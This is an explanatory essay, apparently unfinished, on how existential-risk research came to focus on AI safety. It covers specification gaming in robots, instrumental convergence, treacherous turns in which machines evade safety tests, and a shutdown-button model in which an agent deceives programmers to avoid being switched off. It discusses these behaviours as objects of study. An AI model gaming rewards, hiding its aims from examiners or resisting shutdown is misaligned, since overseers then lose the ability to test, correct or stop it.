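# Why existential risk research turned to AI safety, and what studying present-day AI failures can show

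## Existential risk, AI safety and specification gaming explained

Existential risk research studies dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects. The field took shape in the early 2000s. Artificial intelligence (AI) was one of many dangers in its early catalogues, along with asteroids, nuclear war and engineered viruses, but later became its main subject. The machines that worried researchers did not exist, so many studied smaller failures in existing machines. They focused especially on specification gaming, in which a system does exactly what its instructions reward but not what its designers wanted.

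### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the usual definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure. A genocide is local and, for the people it destroys, terminal. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity.

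Under the second half of the definition, an existential catastrophe can occur without humanity dying out. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A permanent worldwide tyranny would meet his definition even if billions of people were still alive.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader and vaguer term than "existential risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it loosely for any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They counted a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people. They declined to set a threshold between the two, though Baum (2009), in a review, read the upper figures as a rough threshold.

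The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe. It killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of people alive at the time, but humanity recovered. An asteroid several kilometres across is an existential risk because its impact might leave nobody to recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic class all existential risks as global catastrophic risks, most of which are not existential.

Some writers use "existential" more narrowly. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a 2022 law in which the US Congress defined existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, which excludes permanent tyranny. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also kept to extinction, because researchers can agree more easily on what extinction is and that it would be bad than on what counts as humanity's lost potential. The wider definition is more common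 in this literature.

Nobody can learn from experience how to prevent an existential catastrophe. Engineers make aircraft safer by examining crashes, but an existential catastrophe would leave no one to investigate it, so precautions have to come first. Whether something counts as an existential risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk of its time because people had to decide on the knowledge they had. A risk in this sense, including one from AI, can be worth taking seriously and still turn out to have been zero.

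### AI safety and alignment

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, including systems that nobody has built yet. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, to cover only the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. The broader sense also includes harms such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Critch and Krueger used a separate term, "existential safety", for work on existential risks, and judged that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose such risks.

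Alignment is narrower than safety and means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An aligned system can still be unsafe, since a model that faithfully helps a terrorist design a virus is doing what its user intends. Misalignment can also be fairly harmless, as when a cleaning robot leaves the carpet dusty. Existential risk researchers worry about misalignment combined with great capability, meaning skill at difficult tasks. Capability is separate from alignment, so a system can be very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

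### How reinforcement learning works

Much of the evidence on misaligned behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system, or "agent", observes its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number calculated by a rule the designers chose (the "reward function"). A training program adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely and those followed by low reward less likely. The cycle repeats, often millions of times.

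This process produces a "policy", a way of choosing an action in each situation. Researchers write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and training is a search for a policy that makes J(π) as large as possible. Chess programs, walking robots and chatbots can all learn this way. The reward might be a win, the distance covered or a rating from a second model that imitates human judgement.

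The designers write the reward function with a goal in mind, but training acts only on the number the function outputs.

### A cleaning robot and its camera

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People usually call this "reward hacking" when the system learns from reward or receives its score as a reward.

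*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office robot that helps illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the office contains ten messes, all in view of the robot's camera. At the end of every minute, the robot loses one point for each mess it sees. Clearing a mess takes one minute, and so does hanging a cloth over the camera.

If the robot cleans, nine messes remain in view after the first minute, eight after the second, and so on down to none after the tenth, so it loses 9 + 8 + ... + 1 + 0 = 45 points. If it spends the first minute covering its camera, it sees no messes at the end of any minute and loses no points.

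| What the robot does | Score after ten minutes | Messes left |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −100 | 10 |
| Cleans one mess a minute | −45 | 0 |
| Covers its camera | 0 | 10 |

Running the robot for longer doesn't help. The cleaning robot stops losing points after ten minutes, when the office is clean, but it never makes up the 45 points. If people keep dropping coffee cups, the gap grows.

No one has to program anything like deceit for this to happen. Early in training the robot moves more or less at random. Sometimes it clears a mess and scores a little better than it would by standing still, so the training program makes cleaning more likely. If a random movement drapes a cloth over the lens, the score jumps, and the training program makes that more likely instead. Whether the robot finds this trick depends on how widely it explores. A poor learner might never find it and would keep cleaning,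 which looks like good behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that a very good algorithm may exploit a small error in the task description that a weaker one would never find.

The obvious fix is to reward the robot with a point for each mess it clears. Covering the camera then earns nothing, while clearing ten messes earns ten points. But the robot can tip out a wastepaper bin in one minute and clear it up in the next, earning an extra point every two minutes indefinitely. Amodei and colleagues mention this version too. Another fix is to subtract points for messes that exist, whether or not the robot sees them. This is what the designer wanted, but something has to count the messes, and the robot has only its camera.

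Real systems have done similar things. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up one block and placing it on another is hard for a robot arm. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. The researchers could have added conditions, such as requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but it is easy to leave one out.

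### Malfunctions and goal misgeneralisation

Specification gaming differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as a jammed motor, because every part of the machine still works. When a robot covers its camera, for example, its learning algorithm has found the highest score available. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behavior to the description of the task, and they add that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms may take the loophole as a good sign.

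A malfunction and specification gaming can look identical from outside. If the robot's lens fogs over by itself, the robot sees no messes and scores zero in a dirty office, exactly as if it had covered the camera with the cloth. The difference shows when someone fixes the problem. The robot with the fogged lens goes back to cleaning once the lens is clear, while a robot with the camera-covering policy will put the cloth back after it is removed.

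The loophole can also come from a fault outside the learning system. One simulated robot was meant to walk, but a bug in the simulator's physics let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The robot's learning had not malfunctioned, and its behaviour still counts as specification gaming.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to separate from specification gaming. The training objective is correct, but the system still learns a wrong goal, which shows only in new situations. In a modified version of the example, a human inspector walks round the office and counts the messes, so covering the camera earns nothing and the reward measures what the designer cares about. If the messes in every training office happened to lie on blue carpet, a robot that had learned to remove messes and a robot that had learned to scrub blue carpet would both get full marks in training. In an office with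 a grey floor and one blue rug, the second robot would scrub the clean rug and leave the ten messes around it.

That robot has kept all its skill, so it finds the rug and scrubs it well. Amodei and colleagues discuss the broader problem of bad behaviour outside the training environment, which also includes robots that become incompetent there. The score helps distinguish the carpet-scrubbing robot's failure from specification gaming. A robot that games its specification gets a high score while leaving the office dirty. If the inspector followed the carpet-scrubbing robot into the new office, the robot would score terribly, losing ten points every minute. The first robot needs a better reward function, while the second needs more varied training offices.

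The diagnosis is often less clear with a real system. The reward may come from a learned model that nobody can fully inspect, so it is hard to tell whether the objective was correct.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two uses in this literature. One is the proxy objective, a measurable quantity that designers train a system on in place of what they want. For example, the number of messes in view of the camera is a proxy objective for a clean office. Designers use proxies because measuring what they want at every step of training is impractical or impossible, and this is usually a sensible choice.

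In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues worked out when a proxy can mislead. They call a true reward and its proxy hackable if the two rank some pair of policies, or courses of action, in opposite order. In the notation above, J_true(π) > J_true(π′) while J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) for some policies π and π′. Cleaning and covering the camera are two such policies.

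Their example is a robot cleaning a house where a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A proxy that counts clean rooms ranks the attic and bedroom together (two rooms, true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (one room, true value 3), so a robot that maximises it can choose the worse result. Rounding off the values is enough to cause this, even if no one makes a silly mistake.

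Engineers encounter specification gaming in routine work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, describes a drone that is rewarded for providing coverage and hovers near its users while its battery drains dangerously. It also describes language models that write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. It advises logging the real measure of success separately from the training reward, which helps if such a measure exists.

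A proxy problem is a failure in a present-day system that researchers study because it may share a cause with failures in stronger systems. The flipped Lego block was a trivial accident, but it is of interest because its cause, a strong search for reward combined with a loose description of the task, might also operate in a system that manages a power grid or does scientific research.

The proxy objective is part of the system's training, and it fails when a high score no longer goes with the intended result. Researchers use a proxy problem to study a future failure through a present one. This doesn't work if the two failures have different causes, or if a fix for the present one doesn't work on the future one. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that safety methods which work on current systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

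Much therefore depends on how well present AI failures represent those of stronger systems. Why did researchers who started with asteroids, plagues and nuclear arsenals turn to AI, a danger they could not yet observe? And what can they learn about stronger systems from the failures of present ones?

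## Before 2014: how AI came to head the list of catastrophic risks

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, listed roughly in order of how probable he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, because someone might release microscopic machines that copy themselves and eat the living world. Nuclear war was second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone will switch off was third. A genetically engineered virus came fifth, and natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming took the last three places. He meant the order only as a starting point for discussion.

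Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2002 example is a case of specification gaming on a very large scale. Someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom thought a superintelligence with faulty goals might take over and limit the future to a small part of what it could have been. A few people who controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals might do the same. He still recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

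The astronomer Martin Rees was more sceptical of such ideas in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, Rees placed two writers on superhuman AI, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Rees compared belief in a coming "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to follow, to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Burden and his co-authors call this scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody had yet supported the claims with a formal theory or observations.

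By 2008 AI had moved up the list of catastrophic risks, at least among people who studied them. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, circulated an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks that July. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the participants' median estimates of the chance of each disaster before 2100.

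| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
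| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Participants rated AI and nanotech weapons, another technology that nobody had built, as equally likely to cause extinction and more likely than any other risk on the list. They ranked natural pandemics near the bottom for extinction, though they thought pandemics very likely to kill a million people. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

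These numbers are weak evidence about the dangers themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat them with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a danger more weight when a list spells it out. People who go to a conference on global catastrophes probably also worry about them more than most people do. The survey does show that by 2008 this small community ranked AI level with the worst dangers it considered.

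### The Singularity Institute's change of aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. In 2024 the chief executive of the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that this aim rested on an assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

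Yudkowsky had worked out a case for building superintelligence in 1997, and he later took it apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The case starts from uncertainty about whether life has any meaning. Let p be the probability that it does, and let V be the value of building a superintelligence if so. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth 0. The expected value of building the machine is then

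p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV.

The case where life is meaningless adds nothing to the sum, so we should act as though life has meaning. People have argued for millennia about what that meaning is, which suggests we need a superintelligence to find out. If someone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, the young Yudkowsky could answer that either this would be right, or nothing would be right or wrong and the objection would have no force.

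The flaw in the argument is its assumption that V is positive, not the multiplication. It takes V to be positive because it assumes that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't noticed he was making this assumption. He was also in a hurry, because he feared that nanotech weapons would arrive before superintelligence could protect anyone from them.

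Yudkowsky's view changed in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described design features that would make an AI benevolent, so by then he already thought that designers had to make an AI behave well. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he admitted that at that point he still hadn't really believed he could fail. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, worked out what they would have done if anyone had carried them out, and decided that he had to stop and would not build such a machine until he knew it was safe.

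MIRI, which took its present name in 2013, places the change between 2000 and 2003. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. Both could be accurate if the institute first stopped trying to hurry the creation of AI and only later gave up on building it. Burden and his co-authors say that the exact date of the shift is unclear.

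Yudkowsky's reversal shows how much depended on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. If that claim is true, the quickest route to superintelligence is also a safe one, but if it is false, a superintelligence might pursue any goal. The reversal does not prove that AI is dangerous.

### The argument for AI risk, step by step

The oldest part of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us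 how to control it.

Good's definition guarantees the first improvement but not the speed of later ones. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the last, the tenth takes about 17 hours and all ten are finished within two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements are made first, the tenth takes 512 years. An explosion needs something like the first pattern, and we can't tell from Good's reasoning which to expect.

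In 2012 Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Reversing the sign of the scores would make it search just as skilfully for the quickest way to lose. If a superintelligence is a planner of this kind, its planning ability does not determine its goals.

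The orthogonality thesis contradicts the assumption behind Yudkowsky's 1997 argument, but it is only a claim about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence that cares about people or one that cares only about paperclips, and doesn't establish how likely either is.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason why a machine with a strange goal, such as only making paperclips, would harm anyone. He proposed that systems with goals will tend to develop certain "drives" whatever those goals are. A machine cannot make paperclips once it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It will make fewer paperclips if someone changes its goal to making staples, so it has a reason to resist the change. It can make more with better software and more material, so it has reasons to improve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro also expected such systems to make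 themselves more rational, since muddled planning wastes effort.

Bostrom extended this idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means. Instrumental convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones. The machine needs no fear or survival instinct to guard its off switch, because it does this, like ordering steel wire, as a means to its final goal.

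Burden and his co-authors use Bostrom's paperclip maker to show why a more modest goal might not help. Suppose its designers ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The machine scores 1 if it has made them and 0 if it hasn't, so its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded. One count might put that probability at 99.9 per cent, and a second might raise it to 99.99 per cent. Since the machine can never reach complete certainty, another count always adds a little to its expected score, and the goal includes no penalty for the material used in counting. In the extreme case, the machine has an incentive to turn the planet into a device for counting paperclips. The designers could deduct points for using materials, but they would also have to think of everything else they cared about.

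Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine fulfils its final goal in a way its programmers would hate. John Danaher, summarising the book for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, wrote that Bostrom also expected many harmless failures. The danger came from the machine's abilities, which could make a single failure spectacularly bad.

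Burden and his co-authors compress the case, up to and including the book, into roughly three steps:

1. Progress in AI will come in a sudden jump, producing a general, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the rest of the world.
2. Almost any goal it might have would lead to an existential catastrophe, because of instrumental convergence.
3. Building it will therefore lead to an existential catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

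The argument's first step, a sudden jump in AI capability, is less essential than its assumption that AI would have goals. Technologies usually follow slightly worse versions of themselves, which makes a sudden jump less likely, but many systems that improve gradually could also end up taking control from people. The book treats a superintelligence as consistently maximising a score, though humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, often don't behave like that. Burden and his co-authors accept that a superintelligence might not either, but they think it plausible that companies will build goal-directed systems because these would be better at profitable work such as trading shares.

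The argument reached a wide audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, described the book as a bestseller arguing that true AI might be more dangerous than any previous technology, even nuclear weapons.

### Humanity's survival record

A list of dangers also needs some way of comparing them. For natural dangers there is a long record to go by, since our species has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and diseases for about 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes is r in any one year, and stays the same, the chance of surviving T years is

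(1 − r)^T.

| Yearly chance of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 6 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 82% |

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival in this way to put an upper bound of 1 in 14,000 on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. At a higher rate, we would have been extremely unlikely to survive this long. The true rate could be far lower, as the bottom rows of the table suggest. Even at the upper bound, the chance of extinction from natural causes between 2008 and 2100 would be only about 0.7 per cent. If the Oxford participants' estimate of a 19 per cent total chance was roughly right, nearly all of that risk had to come from human activity.

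Bostrom had made the same point without the figures in 2002, but he also raised a serious objection to it, which is that only survivors can look back on their record. If natural disasters wiped out intelligent life on all but one of a million planets, the inhabitants of the remaining planet would see a long, unbroken history and might wrongly conclude that their world was safe. Bostrom thought there might be a way round this, because if disasters were frequent we might expect to find ourselves living earlier in human history than we do. But he said that making this argument properly required a theory of how to reason from one's own existence, and that no such theory was yet available. He based his own ranking on direct study of the separate dangers.

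New technologies have no comparable record. People had lived with nuclear weapons for 63 years by the time of the Oxford survey. If nuclear war had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 53 per cent chance of surviving that long. We can therefore infer very little from our survival about whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or a hundredth of that. Superintelligence has not been built, so it has no record.

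However, a technology isn't dangerous just because it has no track record. The same reasoning would leave extinction possible from any untried invention. It explains why researchers gave more attention to new technologies than to asteroids, but not which new technology deserves the most.

### Why AI ranked above engineered pandemics

Engineered viruses are also new, so the survival record cannot explain why AI ranked above them. Bostrom gave no reason in 2002 for placing superintelligence one place higher, and the 2008 survey reported participants' estimates but not their reasoning. However, participants thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone.

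The chance of extinction from some cause is the chance that it produces a disaster, defined here as at least a billion deaths, multiplied by the chance that nobody survives the disaster. Suppose that one person held all the median views. That person would put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic (10 per cent times 20 per cent) and 5 per cent for AI (5 per cent times 100 per cent). Medians from a group need not fit together so neatly, but they suggest that participants thought a disaster from AI was less likely than one from an engineered pandemic, but harder to survive.

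The argument in *Superintelligence* offers an explanation for this. A virus spreads without a plan, so it can miss people on remote islands, and survivors can study it and develop a vaccine. A superintelligence whose goal conflicted with human interests would have a reason to act against survivors, who might switch it off or want the resources it was using. Humans would also lack the advantage in intelligence that they have over every disease, so the superintelligence could anticipate their countermeasures.

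Bostrom's hope that superintelligence might help with other dangers is another reason to work on AI first, though it has more to do with priorities than with how likely each risk is. A safe superintelligence might help prevent pandemics, but a universal vaccine would do nothing about an unsafe superintelligence.

The case for worrying more about viruses than about AI is that viruses exist. Bostrom described how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive for mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Nobody in 2002 or 2014 could point to a comparable accident with a superintelligence. Each step from Good to Bostrom was reasoning about a machine that no one had seen, and anyone who distrusts long chains of such reasoning could sensibly have put engineered pandemics first. Putting AI first meant accepting,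 without any observed example, the argument's conclusion that AI disasters would be close to total.

### Garfinkel and the aeroplane windows

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the same institute, later objected to the step from "almost any goal" to "the goal a real machine will have". In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that the classic arguments had received far too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers now depended on them.

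Garfinkel asked listeners to consider an aeroplane whose windows can each be open or closed. With 100 windows there are 2^100 combinations, a number with 31 digits, and only one has every window closed, so almost every possible aeroplane has at least one open window. That doesn't imply that the next aeroplane off the production line will have one, because engineers don't pick designs at random and have excellent reasons to pick the one with every window closed.

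He made a similar point about the goals of living things. Evolution did not give people a desire to tear up the furniture in a room, even though most of the preferences they could have about the matter in it would involve doing so. This is because there are many more ways for objects to be in pieces than in one piece. A count of possible designs may be some guide to a future technology, but it matters more whether the process that produces the technology tends to favour harmless designs.

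Garfinkel had three reasons to think AI development might do so. Engineers can already train machines to do things that nobody knows how to specify exactly, such as recognising faces, and he asked why human preferences should be different. People also ordinarily count understanding what an operator means as part of intelligence, so it would be odd to end up with a very capable machine that badly misunderstands its instructions. Finally, if progress is gradual, weaker systems will show milder versions of any serious fault before a stronger one can do irreparable damage.

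Burden and his co-authors accept that counting possible designs is a weak argument by itself. They find the evidence unclear on whether developers will face strong pressure to avoid systems with dangerous instrumental goals. Gradual progress would give people time to notice and correct bad behaviour, but a system's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if its other abilities did not. It could then hide its aims while people were relying on warnings. They also agree that understanding intentions is part of being capable, but they worry that alignment research is proving harder than capability research, so developers could build very powerful systems before they know how to align them.

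Part of this reply assumes what is in dispute. Burden and his co-authors say that even a slightly misaligned system would be fatal if it were powerful enough, which is close to the conclusion Garfinkel wanted someone to establish. The point about deception is stronger, because it exposes a weakness in the aeroplane comparison. Selection favours harmless designs when the people selecting can detect the harmful ones. Anyone can see an open window, and an aeroplane with one will fail its first test, but a trained system's goal is not visible in that way. Developers choose among systems by how they behave and score, and the office robot that covered its camera would have passed any test that measured only the score.

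Even a machine that understood perfectly well what its designers meant might still pursue what its training rewarded, a possibility the orthogonality thesis leaves open. Garfinkel's examples show that training can produce subtle and useful behaviour, but they give less assurance about what a system would do once it could get a higher score in some other way.

Despite his criticisms, Garfinkel wanted AI safety research to keep growing, since the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them. He counted it among the best ways to influence the long-term future. But he was uneasy about telling people already doing good work on other problems that AI was far more important, and he wanted to see much better arguments before advising them to switch.

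## 2000 to 2015: studying machines that did not exist yet

Researchers who worried about superintelligence before 2015 had to work out how such a machine might behave, and how people might keep control of it, when nobody knew how to build one. Most of the methods engineers use to make things safe were no help, and many computer scientists thought the work had started too early.

### What made the subject hard to study

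The most obvious difficulty was that researchers had no advanced AI system to observe. AI safety engineering already had two tools, testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a program will behave). In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) pointed out that both tools lack foresight, because they work only on a particular system that already exists (passage reprinted in MIRI, 2014). They also expected that people would be no more able to monitor the decisions of advanced systems than to check all the arithmetic computers already did.

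Researchers also had no record of past cases, as they do for asteroids and natural diseases. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, described this problem in 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Nobody has dealt with machines more intelligent than people, he wrote, so nobody can collect statistics on which ones are safe. AI researchers normally run many experiments before drawing a conclusion, but he thought that on this question they had to reason more like social scientists.

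Nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, and Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence only by what it could do. It might be a set of logical rules, a trained network or a simulated brain, and a precaution that suited one design might make no sense for another. For example, programmers can inspect a machine's written goal only if it has one.

Mistakes also took a long time to discover. A chess programmer with a bad idea can find out the same day, when the program starts losing games, but someone with a mistaken theory of superintelligence might not find out for decades. Other mathematicians could check whether the conclusion of a proof about an imaginary machine followed from its assumptions, but they had no way to check the assumptions themselves.

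Even with a finished machine to test, researchers might not have learned much about whether it was safe, because a system cleverer than its examiners might defeat their tests. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) described a machine that does what its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to stop them correcting it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". Suppose examiners think a machine is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that safe machines always pass their test while dangerous ones fail it nine times in ten. A pass then cuts the chance of danger from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But if dangerous machines can recognise the test and behave well during it, a pass leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

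If a safe machine and a deceptive one would both behave well, good behaviour can't count as evidence against deception, which is a problem for the theory as well as for the examiners. Burden and his co-authors say that many of the period's problems seemed intractable partly because a superintelligence was, by definition, always able to outsmart humanity. A weaker machine might try to deceive people and get caught, but researchers had no such machine to study.

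### Thought experiments, analogies and forecasts

Researchers could use thought experiments without any equipment. In one from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell a machine to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The machine finds out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, drugs everyone, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off. The programmers had planned for the machine to make mistakes about what satisfies people, but had not considered that satisfaction might be the wrong goal.

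A story like this can show that an instruction allows an outcome the person who gave it would hate, but not how likely that outcome is, because the storyteller chose the machine, the goal and the lack of other safeguards. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments often relied on toy cases and fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power", and doubted that these were strong evidence.

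Other arguments used history. Bengio recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it cautious to assume that it would happen and prepare. Szilard's attitude makes sense when the possible harm is large, but we remember the story because the chain reaction worked. There was also a fear that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which did not happen.

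Analogies are easy to find for either side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had heard people argue that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article, he preferred to compare us with chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it. His comparison is better because the worry is about machines that plan, and calculators don't. But it assumes that the machines will have plans of their own, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

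Researchers could also ask experts for forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey in which AI scientists gave an average probability of 8 per cent to an "existential catastrophe" from high-level machine intelligence, and 40 per cent to an outcome "on balance good". It also warned that these scientists are experts at building things like search engines, but that their record at predicting AI progress is mixed at best. A survey like this can show that a worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but the probabilities it reports are still guesses.

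People could also read the same survey answers in opposite ways. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. He took "more than 25 years" to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the experts who chose it saw no threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that his headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

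### Idealised agents

The most technical work of the period studied idealised agents, mathematical descriptions of perfect decision-makers. The standard one is the expected utility maximiser. Its utility function gives each outcome a number. For each possible action, it multiplies every outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. This model let researchers study a machine's incentives without knowing how anyone would build it.

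According to *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI studied imaginary machines by looking for problems that people could not solve even if they had lots of computing power and the machine had very simple goals. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, includes a mathematical version of the examiners' problem called "Vingean reflection", which is how an agent can reason reliably about another agent with far more computing power, without simulating it.

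One argument for working this way comes from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. No real computer could do this, but his description made clear what practical chess programs had to approximate. Critics of MIRI answered that assuming unlimited computing power removes the hard part of the problem, and that theories of perfect reasoners had done little to help anyone build a real AI.

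A proof about an idealised agent can show that a machine with a given goal and way of choosing has an incentive to do something, but not that anyone will build such a machine.

### The shutdown button

Russell thought that perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers to worries about superintelligence was that we could simply switch it off. Alan Turing had raised the same possibility but had little confidence in it. Soares and colleagues examined it using an idealised agent, rather than designing a button for real machines. They wanted a small model of what they called corrigibility, which means that a system cooperates with people who try to correct it or turn it off.

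The agent in their model takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts again. The agent gets utility from its ordinary work if they don't press the button, and a fixed payoff, s, for shutting down if they do. The programmers choose the size of s.

Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that carrying on is worth 9 to the agent and that there is an even chance of somebody pressing the button. The agent can prevent this at a cost of 1, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. For the same cost, it can make sure that somebody does press the button. If it does neither, its expected utility is

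½ × 9 + ½ × s.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents shutdown | Brings about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | **8** | −1 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 8 | **19** |
| 9 | **9** | 8 | 8 |

If shutting down is worth 0, the agent prevents it, because 8 is more than 4.5. It would leave the button alone only if the chance of anyone pressing it were below 1 in 9.

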